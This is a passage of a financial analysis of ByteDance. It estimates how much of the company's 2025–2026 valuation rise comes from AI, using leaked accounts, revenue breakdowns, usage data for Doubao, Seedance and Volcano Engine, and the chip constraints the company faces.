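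These prices can't be used to work out how much of the increase was due to AI. General Atlantic sold a month after the Trump administration cleared the deal for TikTok's American business, so some of the rise from $480 billion to $550 billion was probably relief that the app would survive there. Capital Today had paid its high price before the clearance, though it may have expected the settlement. Hu attributes the price above $600 billion to several businesses, including Douyin's cash and TikTok's reach as well as Doubao. For the large funds in 2025, The Standard cites ByteDance's strong revenue growth and a wider rally in Chinese technology shares, which was set off by DeepSeek's AI rather than ByteDance's own.

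### Shares in the AI business

A price for the AI business alone would be much better evidence, and ByteDance has taken a step towards one. It plans to offer employees in its AI division 300 million shares that track the value of that business, according to The Business Times. Tracking shares tie a reward to one part of a company without splitting it off, so holders gain if that part does well, even if the rest does badly. The new shares would add to the better equity terms that ByteDance already gives its AI staff.

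The plan doesn't yet put a value on the AI business. Its 300 million tracking shares can't be compared with ByteDance's 1.65 billion or so ordinary shares, because a company can divide a business into as many tracking shares as it likes. A valuation requires a price per share and the fraction of the business that the shares represent, and the report of the plan gave neither. If each share were worth $10 and all 300 million together represented a tenth of the AI business, for example, the whole business would be worth $30 billion, but it would be worth $6 billion if they represented half.

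Even when a price appears, ByteDance will probably have set it. The company will want the shares to look cheap to new recruits, with plenty of room to rise, so an early price may well be too low. A later buyback of tracking shares would be more useful, especially if ByteDance also published the AI division's accounts.

The plan is mild evidence against Hoogewerf's stronger claim. If AI had caused nearly all of the recent rise in ByteDance's ordinary shares, those shares would already reward AI staff for their work, and the company would have less need to create another kind. But ByteDance is also competing for researchers with AI companies whose shares might multiply in value, which the shares of a $400 billion company are unlikely to do. That could be reason enough to create the new shares, even if AI did drive up the price of the ordinary ones.

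## What ByteDance's revenue and profit say about the gain

ByteDance's revenue grew by about 30% in the year to mid-2026, while Hurun's valuation of the company rose by about 52% in dollars. Ordinary growth could therefore account for more than half of the rise. Profit fell over the same period, mainly because of AI spending, so attributing Zhang's gain to AI mostly means attributing it to income that ByteDance has not yet earned.

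### The leaked accounts

ByteDance publishes no financial statements, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from unnamed people who have seen the figures. On 15 September, The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* first reported the results for the first half of 2026, citing three such people. Revenue rose about 30% to roughly $120 billion, while net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) and other reports repeated The Information's figures without independently confirming them.

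Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that ByteDance's revenue was $43 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and about $48 billion in the second, for a total of about $91 billion. A rise from that total to $120 billion would be 32%, close to the reported rate.

ByteDance's net margin, the share of revenue left as profit, was 26% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). The reported changes imply a margin of 22% to 24% for the first half of 2025. At that margin, ByteDance would have earned $26 billion to $29 billion in the first half of 2026, which is $6 billion to $9 billion more than it did.

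Reports of ByteDance's full-year 2025 profit range from under $10 billion to about $50 billion. The high figure comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg in May 2026. The Information's sources put profit at $42 billion, up 27%, on revenue of about $200 billion, up 29%, according to 董 in *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. The low figure is based on stories published on 20 April 2026, including Caixin's *ByteDance‘s Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026), which reported a fall of more than 70%. ByteDance earned about $33 billion in 2024, according to Fortune, so a fall that large would leave less than $10 billion.

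CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026) names Securities Times as its source, while Caixin cites people familiar with the matter. The April stories nearly match one another on the growth rates of domestic and overseas revenue, so they may all come from one leak.

Different accounting probably explains most of the gap. Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin, replied that the 70% figure followed international accounting standards and included the cost of employee stock options, according to Index.vn. It also included changes in preferred stock, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*. Li said revenue and profit had both grown when those items were excluded.

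Venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which gives them extra rights, such as the right to sell their shares back to the company. International accounting standards can require a company to treat these shares as debt. When the shares become more valuable, the debt grows and the company records a loss, even though it has paid no one. If ByteDance's preferred stock works this way, the rising valuation that made Zhang richer also reduced the company's reported profit.

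The rise in the value of institutions' shares could account for the gap of about $32 billion between the two profit figures. Private valuations of ByteDance rose by about $80 billion between the spring and November of 2025, and institutions own 58% of the company, so their shares would have gained about $46 billion. The $42 billion figure is therefore a better guide to what the business earned, and is the one used below.

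### The cost of AI

ByteDance's planned capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, grew quickly. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in 2026, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025). EqualOcean reported that 85 billion yuan of this was for AI chips and computing centres. By late May ByteDance was discussing spending as much as $70 billion, more than double its 2025 spending, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026).

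ByteDance has confirmed neither number. The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* notes that sources disagree on whether $70 billion is a decision or a possibility. Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft* puts the 2025 total at $25 billion, which conflicts with the Financial Times report that described $23 billion for 2026 as an increase.

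Capital expenditure reduces profit gradually, because a company spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the equipment. If ByteDance's servers last five years, $25 billion spent in 2025 takes $5 billion a year off profit, and $70 billion spent in 2026 would take off another $14 billion a year. Most of the cost of the 2026 plan has therefore yet to be deducted from profit, and the missing first-half profit must have other causes as well. ByteDance also pays for research staff and rented computing, and The Next Web reports that it spends more than $1 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Part of the pressure on margins may be unrelated to AI. Li attributed the lower operating margin in late 2025 to slower growth in Douyin's shopping business and to investment in new businesses.

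In September ByteDance arranged to borrow $29.6 billion. Bloomberg first reported the loan on 3 September, and Reuters gave further details the next day in *ByteDance secures $29.6 billion loan in AI push, sources say* (Wu and Ngui, 2026). ByteDance had asked for $20 billion, but nearly 30 banks offered more, with Chinese banks providing over 60% of the total. The loan is unsecured and runs for three years, with options to extend it by two. ByteDance told the banks the money was for general corporate purposes, but Reuters's sources said it would mainly pay for AI, and one said it would fund projects outside China. ByteDance has agreed to buy capacity in many of the data centres under construction in South-East Asia.

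ByteDance will initially pay 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark US lending rate, according to The Next Web, down from 0.85 on its previous offshore loan. These terms are better evidence that its established business is healthy than that its AI plans will succeed. Those plans attracted lenders, according to the Reuters report, but a bank receives the same interest however well Doubao does. It needs only to be confident that ByteDance can repay, and Douyin and TikTok already bring in enough money for that. The loan is also hard to reconcile with a 70% fall in underlying profit, since the banks had presumably seen the accounts.

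### Where the growth came from

ByteDance does not publish a full breakdown of its revenue. The table combines press reports with estimates from *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (25号观察, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The shopping and local services rows show the value of what customers bought, most of which goes to merchants.

| Part of the business | Growth in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
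|---|---|---|
| All revenue | 29% | about 30% |
| Revenue in China | about 20% | under 20% (estimate) |
| Advertising in China | 10–20% (estimate) | not given |
| Douyin shopping | nearly 30% | about 15% |
| Local services in China, such as restaurant deals | 50% | about 30% (estimate) |
| Overseas revenue | nearly 50% | over 40% (estimate) |
| TikTok Shop | nearly 70% | 92% |

Overseas business has driven much of the growth. In 2024 ByteDance had revenue of $155 billion, about a quarter of it from abroad. Growth of 20% in China and 50% elsewhere would bring the total to about $198 billion in 2025, close to The Information's $200 billion and well above Sacra's estimate of $186 billion. At those rates, overseas business accounted for about 45% of the growth in 2025. It probably remained important in 2026, although the estimates of under 20% growth in China and over 40% abroad are a little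 too low to give 30% overall.

TikTok Shop, which lets people buy goods inside the video app, is a large part of that expansion. EqualOcean reports that its sales doubled or more in both the United States and Europe in 2025. Total sales are less certain. 凤凰网 cites reports of nearly $100 billion for 2025, while 钛媒体 gives $50.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and expects the year's total to pass $100 billion for the first time. If the $50.3 billion was a 92% increase, sales were only about $26 billion in the first half of 2025 and would have had to nearly triple in the second half for the year to approach $100 billion.

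On the lower figures, shoppers spent about $24 billion more through TikTok Shop in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If ByteDance kept a tenth of that in fees (an assumption, since no fee rate is available), it would have gained $2.4 billion in revenue. Merchants also buy advertisements for their goods, so the full effect is probably larger. According to TechNode's summary, both TikTok's international advertising and its shopping business gave revenue a major boost.

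ByteDance disclosed in July that its language-model business had reached annual revenue of $4 billion, according to Caixin (2026). This is a run rate, the amount ByteDance would earn in a year if use stayed at July's average. Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, calls it the largest AI revenue any Chinese company has publicly claimed. It is less than 2% of ByteDance's total revenue, which ran at about $240 billion a year in the first half.

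Volcano Engine, the cloud arm, has a smaller sales target of 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) for access to AI models in the whole of 2026, according to SendTech Times' *ByteDance Raises Volcano Engine AI Revenue Target on Seedance 2.0 Demand*. The two figures may cover different products. Rapid growth could also explain the gap, because the year's total includes the slower early months.

At July's rate, the language-model business would bring in $2 billion in six months. ByteDance's first-half revenue grew by about $28 billion, so AI sales directly accounted for at most 7% of the growth, even if they had been zero a year earlier.

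### Splitting the gain

A company's valuation equals its yearly revenue times its price-to-sales multiple. Hurun's implied valuation of ByteDance rose 52%, from about $325 billion to $495 billion, while revenue rose 30%. The multiple therefore rose 17% (1.52 / 1.30 = 1.17). The stronger yuan raised both ByteDance's revenue and its valuation in dollars, so it has little effect on this result.

If the multiple had stayed the same, 30% more revenue would have raised the valuation to about $423 billion. That accounts for $98 billion of the $170 billion increase, or 57%. The increase in the multiple accounts for the other $72 billion. Zhang's share of that $72 billion is about $15 billion, out of a total gain of about $34 billion on the same basis.

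The multiple also depends on which price and which measure of the business are used. The table compares Hurun's valuation with the price in ByteDance's buybacks.

| Measure of the business | Change | Multiple at Hurun's valuation (+52%) | Multiple at the buyback price (+20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-half revenue, 2025 to 2026 | +30% | +17% | −8% |
| Full-year profit, 2024 to 2025 | +27% | +20% | −6% |
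| First-half profit, 2025 to 2026 | −1% to −9% | +54% to +67% | +21% to +32% |

The buyback price rose more slowly than revenue, so ByteDance was offering its shareholders less for each dollar of sales than a year earlier. By that measure, there was no rise in the price-to-sales multiple to attribute to AI. Private prices give a result closer to Hurun's. They rose 50% between the spring of 2025 and April 2026, which implies a 15% rise in the multiple.

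In the last row of the table, profit fell while the valuation rose, so on this measure the rise in the multiple accounts for more than the whole gain. This supports Hoogewerf's strong claim less than it seems to, since ByteDance's spending on AI caused most of the fall in profit. A rise in the multiple that only makes up for that lost profit has not made Zhang any richer than he would have been without AI.

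A fairer comparison is with what ByteDance would have been worth without the extra investment in AI. If its margin had stayed the same while revenue grew 30%, profit would also have grown 30%. At the same multiple of profit as before, the company would have been worth about $423 billion, which matches the estimate based on revenue. Unless AI also increased revenue, it therefore contributed at most the remaining $72 billion of Hurun's valuation.

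Investors may well have been willing to pay $72 billion for ByteDance's AI business. That is about 18 times the annual run rate of ByteDance's language-model sales, a high price for most businesses, but it isn't extravagant compared with DeepSeek's valuation. Hoogewerf put DeepSeek, which he described as not yet fully commercial, at more than $50 billion, according to 新浪财经.

ByteDance also hasn't become expensive by American standards. Hurun values it at about 2.1 times its annual revenue. Meta earned almost the same revenue in the first half but was worth $1.7 trillion, more than seven times its annual revenue. Meta's shares are easy to buy and sell, and its owners don't face the same political risks. If investors have become less worried about those risks at ByteDance, they would have valued it at a higher multiple of revenue even without AI.

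### TikTok's settlement in America

The most obvious political risk was that the United States would ban TikTok or force ByteDance to sell it. In January 2026 ByteDance sold 80% of the app's US data-security business to an American-controlled joint venture but kept the operations that earn TikTok's revenue, according to 董. The revenue ByteDance no longer risks losing is worth far more than its remaining 19.9% stake, which is worth about $2.8 billion at Hoogewerf's valuation of the venture, less than 1% of Hurun's valuation of ByteDance.

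Before the deal closed, Fortune put ByteDance's American revenue at around $15 billion, roughly a tenth of its 2024 total. It also cited reports that ByteDance would keep the app's algorithm and that the new company might pay it a licence fee equal to half of TikTok's US profits. If investors in September 2025 saw an even chance of ByteDance losing its American business, and that business made up a tenth of the company's value, the threat would have lowered ByteDance's valuation by 5%. Removing the threat would have added about $17 billion, or nearly a quarter of the re-rating.

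That estimate could be too low, because an American ban might have encouraged other governments to follow. It would be too high if investors already expected a settlement when Hurun valued ByteDance for its 2025 list. The deal may also have increased revenue directly. TikTok has since stepped up its American shopping business, including a programme to attract established brands.

Prices rose sharply after the settlement. Caplight's estimate of ByteDance's value rose from about $330 billion in early 2026 to $630 billion by September, 董 reported. Revenue cannot have nearly doubled so quickly, so most of the increase came either from investors valuing each dollar of revenue more highly or from the correction of an early estimate that was too low. 钛媒体 attributes General Atlantic's price in February to relief about TikTok, growing enthusiasm for AI and hopes that yearly profit would reach $48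 billion.

### AI inside the older business

The case for AI is stronger than ByteDance's AI sales suggest, because much of the revenue AI generates would appear in the accounts as advertising. A better recommendation system keeps people watching longer, which gives ByteDance more chances to show advertisements. It can also choose advertisements that more viewers respond to, which businesses will pay more for. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* calls AI core to both parts of the business but does not estimate how much revenue it adds.

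But The Business Times credits ByteDance's recommendation software with making the company the world's most valuable start-up, and that software is much older than the gain between 2025 and 2026. AI can explain the gain only if it added something new that year.

Revenue growth gives mixed evidence of such an improvement. Meta also grew by 30% in the first half of 2026, while 25号观察 puts growth at Tencent, Alibaba, Pinduoduo and Meituan at around 10%. AI may have made ByteDance and Meta much better at selling advertisements, but weak Chinese spending could also explain the gap, because both companies earn far more outside China than the other four do. Within China, ByteDance's shopping and local services slowed while its AI spending rose. AI may have prevented a worse slowdown, but it evidently did not make up for weaker demand.

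The next table shows how much of the $170 billion increase AI could explain under different assumptions. Each row estimates what ByteDance would have been worth in September 2026 without its recent AI progress, and attributes the rest of Hurun's $495 billion to AI. The revenue effects of 5% and 10% are illustrative.

| Assumption | ByteDance without AI (billion dollars) | AI's share of the gain |
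|---|---|---|
| AI explains the whole re-rating but none of the revenue growth | 423 | 43% |
| As above, but the American settlement explains $17 billion or slightly more | 445 | 30% |
| The settlement counts, and AI also raised revenue by 5% | 424 | 42% |
| The settlement counts, and AI also raised revenue by 10% | 404 | 53% |

On these figures, AI accounts for a large part of the gain even if it added nothing to advertising revenue. For AI to explain "almost all" of the gain, taken here as 90%, ByteDance would have to be worth only about $342 billion without it, with revenue growth of just 5% instead of 30%. If the settlement also added 5% to the valuation, revenue would have to show no growth at all without AI, despite the expansion of TikTok Shop.

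The buyback price leaves less of a gain for AI to explain. Revenue growth of 30% would by itself have raised the price from $200.41 to about $260 a share, but ByteDance was offering only $241.35. AI would have had to raise revenue by about 8% before any of that increase could be attributed to it.

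## How widely ByteDance's AI products are used and sold

In the year between Hurun's two lists, the audience for ByteDance's Doubao more than doubled, and the company's AI models came to process more than ten times as many tokens, the small units of text or other data that models read or produce. Income has grown from a much lower base. Seedance, a video generator that ByteDance sells mainly to businesses, was bringing in about $2 billion a year by June 2026, while Doubao costs far more to run than it earns.

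ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, builds the models behind the Doubao chatbot, Seedance and the Volcano Engine cloud. ByteDance also sells Seed's language models under the Doubao name, so a figure for "Doubao" may refer to the chatbot or the models. User counts refer to the chatbot, and token counts refer to the models.

### Doubao's audience

The research firm QuestMobile estimated that 419 million people opened the Doubao app at least once in September 2026, as 杨 (2026) reported in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. According to 巴九灵, this count of monthly active users was 143.6% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 172 million in September 2025.

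The table adds QuestMobile's first-half figures from 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026) and its figures for use per person from 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

| App | Monthly users, first half of 2026 | Monthly users, September | Uses per person, September | Minutes per person, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 419 million | 72 | 132.5 |
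| Qwen (Alibaba) | 167 million | 158 million | under 20 | not given |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 123 million | about 65 | 136.7 |

Doubao has more users than its two nearest rivals combined, and it gained users while both rivals lost them. About three-quarters of the 546 million people QuestMobile counted using stand-alone AI apps opened Doubao. Its users also return more often than Qwen's. On 30 September Doubao had 181 million users, 43% of its monthly total, while Qwen had 29 million, or 18%.

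Doubao's growth looks much weaker since June. By September the average user opened the app 6.1% less often and spent 7.8% less time in it. If the first-half figure of 382 million is for June, the number of users rose by almost 10% but their total time in the app rose by only about 1%. DeepSeek's remaining users spent 9.5% more time each. QuestMobile attributes the lower frequency across AI apps to fading enthusiasm for agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. School holidays may also have made the quarter unusual. But a buyer who paid a high price for ByteDance in April 2026 probably expected stronger growth.

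Firms like QuestMobile usually estimate audiences by following a sample of phones and scaling up. The estimate will be too high if the sample contains too many keen app users. In monthly figures, someone who asks Doubao one question counts the same as someone who uses it all day. Estimates of Doubao's daily users also differ. *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*, an article by 高 and 陈 (2026) for the business publication LatePost, gave more than 200 million daily users for the first half of the year. QuestMobile's September figure was lower, even though the monthly audience had grown.

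QuestMobile separately counts 639 million users of AI features inside other apps and 783 million users of phone makers' assistants. Alibaba and Tencent can reach people through Alipay and WeChat without a separate AI app, so Doubao's lead over them in overall AI use is probably smaller than the table suggests. But the 419 million also leaves out anyone who uses a ByteDance model only through a phone maker that is a ByteDance customer. Nine of the world's ten largest phone makers use Volcano Engine, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

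### What Doubao earns and costs

高 and 陈 reported that Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from commission on shopping. That is about half a Chinese cent per daily user, and less than $55 million a year. People bought about 10 million yuan of goods through the app each day, according to Now Finance's *字節跳動丨豆包傳每日收入不足百萬* (2026), a summary of the LatePost article.

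LatePost estimated that running Doubao cost tens of millions of yuan a day in May. It based this on Volcano Engine's public prices, the profit margin on ByteDance's models and users' habits. A day's text chat costs only a few Chinese cents per person, but voice calls, video calls and image recognition can cost dozens of times as much. LatePost assumed that each daily user spent 15 to 20 minutes in the app. QuestMobile's September figures imply only about 10, because the average monthly user opened Doubao on about 13 days and spent 132.5 minutes there in total. The actual cost may therefore be lower, although LatePost also left out the cost of the computing centres that ByteDance built to train the models.

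The data firm Xsignal put Doubao's running cost at about 8 billion yuan a year, or more than 30 billion judging by token volume, DoNews reported in *豆包撕掉了“体面”，然后呢？* (2026). The second figure is almost certainly too high for the assistant alone, since the token total includes Volcano Engine's customers and ByteDance's other apps. According to LatePost, Seedance's sales of just over 1 billion yuan a month roughly match Doubao's computing bill, which suggests a cost of about 12 billion yuan a year. If Doubao cost 8 billion to 12 billion yuan a year to run, its income covered no more than 5% of that.

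An extra user therefore affects ByteDance's finances differently on Doubao than on Douyin. DoNews argues that a chatbot can't make money the way mobile apps usually do, by attracting a crowd first and adding advertising and memberships later, because every user adds to the computing bill. That claim seems too strong, because computing gets cheaper and shopping commission might grow. But the 143.6% increase in users did raise ByteDance's costs, and it adds to the company's value only if enough users eventually pay or buy something.

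ByteDance began charging for a premium version of Doubao in June 2026. QuestMobile found that the number of daily users held steady afterwards, which is mildly encouraging but is not a measure of how many people pay. Baidu began charging 59.9 yuan a month for its chatbot in November 2023, then made it free in April 2025 and refunded subscribers. At that price, Doubao would need about 17 million subscribers, only 4% of its monthly users, to cover a yearly computing bill of 12 billion yuan, with nothing left for research.

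ByteDance may find it easier to charge office workers than users of its main Doubao app. It launched Doubao Work, an AI product for office tasks, on 25 August. By 18 November the product had more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in annual recurring revenue from business customers, as 吕 (2026) reported in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in if they continued for a year. Doubao Work had about a twentieth of the main app's daily users, but its sales were running at more than five times the main app's rate in the first half of the year. Most of this growth came after Hurun's snapshot on 1 September, so it can't have contributed much to the valuation.

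### Seedance

Seedance, which turns written instructions and reference material into video, is the clearest case of a ByteDance AI product that makes money. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. By June its sales were running at $2 billion a year, almost all from businesses, with a gross margin of 70%, according to 高 and 陈. About 30% of sales went on servers and the computing needed to make the videos.

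LatePost's comparison of Seedance's sales with Doubao's computing bill slightly overstates how much of the bill Seedance could cover. At a 70% margin, Seedance leaves ByteDance about $1.4 billion (9.4 billion yuan) a year, roughly three-quarters of a 12-billion-yuan bill. ByteDance also spends several hundred million yuan on each full training run of the video models. The margin depends on accounting too, because ByteDance mostly uses chips it owns. If it spreads their cost over five years but they are out of date after three, the real margin is lower.

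Video has some advantages over chat as a business. The video team concentrates on a single model, while language models come in many versions that need frequent retraining and may cost three to five times as much to train in total. ByteDance also has a huge supply of video to train on, and OpenAI created an opening by closing its video app, Sora, according to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg report.

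Growth had already slowed by June, according to Now Finance. ByteDance was planning to launch Seedance 2.5 in early July, which would generate clips of up to 30 seconds and accept up to 50 pieces of reference material. Those improvements might help growth recover somewhat, but the film and advertising companies that buy the product can leave quickly if a rival makes better video.

Seedance 2.0 came out in the same month as General Atlantic's sale of ByteDance shares at a valuation of $550 billion. The timing is equally consistent with Hoogewerf's account that investors are reassessing the company because of AI and with investors' relief over TikTok's American settlement.

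### Volcano Engine and the token count

Volcano Engine charges other companies for each token they use. In June its president, Tan Dai, said that ByteDance's Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day. Daily use had grown 1,500-fold in two years, from 120 billion tokens in May 2024, according to 李 (2026) in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*.

The company's figures point to slowing growth, although Tan said there was no sign of a slowdown. DoNews reported 120 trillion tokens a day in March, so use rose by about 50% in the following three months. At that pace it would grow roughly fivefold in a year, half the tenfold growth that Tan reported for the previous twelve months. Some slowing is natural at this size, and the number of tokens added each month was still very large.

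China was using more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). ByteDance's share would be about 36% if the two totals cover the same kinds of use. In China's narrower public cloud market, Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the 1,944 trillion tokens that customers used in 2025, which 证券时报 describes as first place.

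Volcano Engine's share of the 2025 cloud market comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day. The tenfold growth implies that ByteDance's models were processing up to 18 trillion a day in the middle of that year. Outside customers on the public cloud therefore accounted for perhaps a seventh of the total, and most of the rest came from ByteDance's own products. The two counts may define tokens differently, and the proportion may have changed in 2026, but the headline total clearly does not measure sales.

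Token use isn't a good measure of demand either. A model that reasons at length can use many times more tokens to answer the same question, and an agent may reread the same documents at every step of a task. Video uses an especially large number of tokens. Token use could double without any more people or companies using the models, and nobody outside ByteDance audits the count.

Prices are low as well. The newest model for businesses, Doubao 2.1 Pro, costs 6 yuan per million tokens read and 30 yuan per million produced. Text that the model has recently processed costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens. ByteDance said the overall cost was nearly 80% lower than that of Anthropic's most advanced models. It also reported that more than 200 companies were each using over a trillion tokens a year, double the number of companies at the end of 2025. At 6 yuan per million, a trillion tokens costs 6 million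 yuan, less than $1 million.

ByteDance's actual income per token is lower still. Its annual model revenue in July, which Caixin reported as $4 billion, is about 74 million yuan a day. Over 180 trillion tokens, that is roughly 0.4 yuan per million, a third of the lowest price for Doubao 2.1 Pro. This is probably because so much of the use is internal, some models are cheaper, and large customers get discounts.

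The known income figures overlap, and they cover different periods.

| Product | Income | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao app, first half of 2026 | under 1 million yuan a day | under $0.06 billion |
| Seedance, June | $2 billion a year | $2 billion |
| Language-model business, July | $4 billion a year | $4 billion |
| Doubao Work, business customers, November | over 2 billion yuan a year | $0.3 billion |
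| Volcano Engine model access, 2026 target | 15 billion yuan | $2.2 billion |

If the $4 billion includes Seedance, video accounts for half of it. If Seedance is separate, the combined rate was about $6 billion, or 2.5% of ByteDance's total revenue at the first-half pace. AI sales would then account for at most 11% of first-half revenue growth, compared with 7% using the language-model figure alone.

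ByteDance's leaders evidently see business customers as a better prospect than consumers. According to 高 and 陈, a senior executive visited Anthropic in the spring, and ByteDance soon began moving computing power and other resources from consumer products to business ones. LatePost's sources said top management had told Volcano Engine to increase revenue from model access tenfold and expand abroad faster. ByteDance also expanded the team that checks training data from about 1,500 people to more than 3,000, to prepare material for programming models.

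### What the AI business might be worth

Hurun values the Doubao brand at 8.5 billion yuan. Zhang owns a fifth of ByteDance, so his share of the brand would be about 1.7 billion yuan, less than 1% of the 200 billion yuan Hurun added to its estimate of his fortune.

Unlike a business valuation, a brand value is usually an estimate of how much extra a business earns because customers know and trust its name. It leaves out the models, the computing centres, the staff and any customers who would buy the same service under another name. Film studios presumably choose Seedance for its video, and Volcano Engine's customers care about price and quality. If the estimate starts from current earnings, a chatbot that earns almost nothing will also have a low brand value, however much it might earn later.

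Doubao was the most valuable of the eight Chinese AI brands on Hurun's list, according to the Shanghai government. DeepSeek's brand, if Hurun ranked it, was therefore worth less than $1.3 billion. Hoogewerf valued DeepSeek as a company at more than $50 billion. Because a brand can be worth so much less than its company, the brand ranking is weak evidence against his explanation of Zhang's gain.

The rise in ByteDance's valuation is harder to justify by its AI profits. If AI accounts for all $72 billion of the rise that revenue growth doesn't explain, and investors are willing to pay 20 times yearly profit for it, they must expect the AI business to earn about $3.6 billion a year. That multiple is generous, since Hurun valued ByteDance as a whole at about 12 times its 2025 profit. On the estimates above, Seedance's gross profit of $1.4 billion and Doubao's computing bill of $1.2 billion to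 $1.8 billion roughly cancel out, before any research costs. Volcano Engine's other model sales may be profitable, but they would have to be very profitable to bring AI earnings to $3.6 billion a year today.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, was worth $30 billion in June and had annual recurring revenue of $200 million in April, according to DoNews. That is 150 times revenue, compared with 18 times for ByteDance's AI business on the $72 billion figure. Investors could reasonably have added tens of billions of dollars to ByteDance's valuation for AI during 2026. They would have been paying for a profit that the business has yet to make, at a time when valuations were high across the Chinese AI industry.

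### How good the models are

ByteDance reported in June that Doubao 2.1 Pro matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on several important tests, including some for programming and agents. According to 证券时报, the company also placed the model alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and claimed world-leading results in operating phone apps and understanding video. ByteDance made these comparisons itself, and American labs have since released stronger models. ByteDance's Seed team admitted to weaknesses in the hardest open-ended tasks and in solving research problems.

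By November Seed still had no language model near the top of the main international rankings, according to IT之家, and its last major update was the June release. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had overtaken ByteDance, once among the country's AI pioneers. Doubao Work now offers three outside models, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, alongside ByteDance's own. This suits customers, and ByteDance can make money from AI without having the best model, but selling rivals' models suggests that its own are not better at everything.

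Chinese models are closer to American ones than ever. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the best Chinese models about 3% behind in October and credits DeepSeek and a growing number of other developers. That figure isn't a score for ByteDance's Seed, and it would mean little on an easy test, where all good models score near the top. ByteDance is much stronger in video, where Seedance competes with the best in the world.

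### Zhang's part in the work

Zhang now spends much of his time helping to set ByteDance's AI strategy, five years after he stepped down as chief executive. In 2025 he recruited Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind to lead the Seed team, which has about 1,000 researchers and engineers. Seed also works on robots and virtual reality. In October 2026 it set up a safety and alignment department with about ten core researchers, which IT之家 describes as the first separate department of its kind at a large Chinese AI lab.

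At a recent meeting of all the AI staff, Zhang forecast that ByteDance would catch up in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest and said it was able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, as 范 (2026) reported in *张一鸣谈字节AI*. The Business Times reported that his goal was to compete with the leading American labs within three years. Three years from November 2026 is late 2029, the early end of Zhang's forecast.

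He named training data as the most pressing problem. According to IT之家, he said that Seed's models learn from a dataset several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the top American labs. Taken literally, that means at least a hundred times smaller, which is hard to believe given how well Seed's models perform. The sources in 范's report said only that the dataset was still too small.

Zhang also told staff not to rely too much on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is an easy way to improve scores, but he has argued against using other companies' output to gain a brief place in the rankings. ByteDance is instead training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which would put it in the same size class as Anthropic's largest. It also planned to launch an assistant similar to Meta's Muse, a voice assistant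 that can carry out tasks, within weeks of the November meeting.

Although Zhang's fortune supposedly rose "on the back of AI", he is cautious about how far his company has got. His caution may be partly a way to get staff to work harder. But it also fits the evidence on Seed's language models, and it suggests that investors who value ByteDance as a leading AI company are judging it by its audience and prospects.

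### Chips

A larger model needs more chips, and ByteDance can't freely buy the best ones. Training a leading language or video model requires Nvidia's processors or Google's equivalents, according to 高 and 陈, and both are expensive and hard to get. Demand was so high that Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, according to a source cited by The Business Times.

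Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, especially for video. A language model generates its answer piece by piece and uses the preceding text each time, so it needs a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. Seedance can process a large batch of data together, which makes those connections less important and lets ByteDance use a wider range of chips. The chip shortage is therefore a bigger threat to Zhang's plans for language models than to Seedance, which already makes money. The shortage also limits Doubao, which would use even more computing power if ByteDance had more chips for training and Chinese manufacturers could supply more for running the models.

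Chinese companies have got around the shortage by renting computing power abroad. A company could, for example, use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing them. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). ByteDance is particularly exposed because it has agreed to buy data-centre capacity in South-East Asia. How much it loses will depend on how many licences the US government grants.

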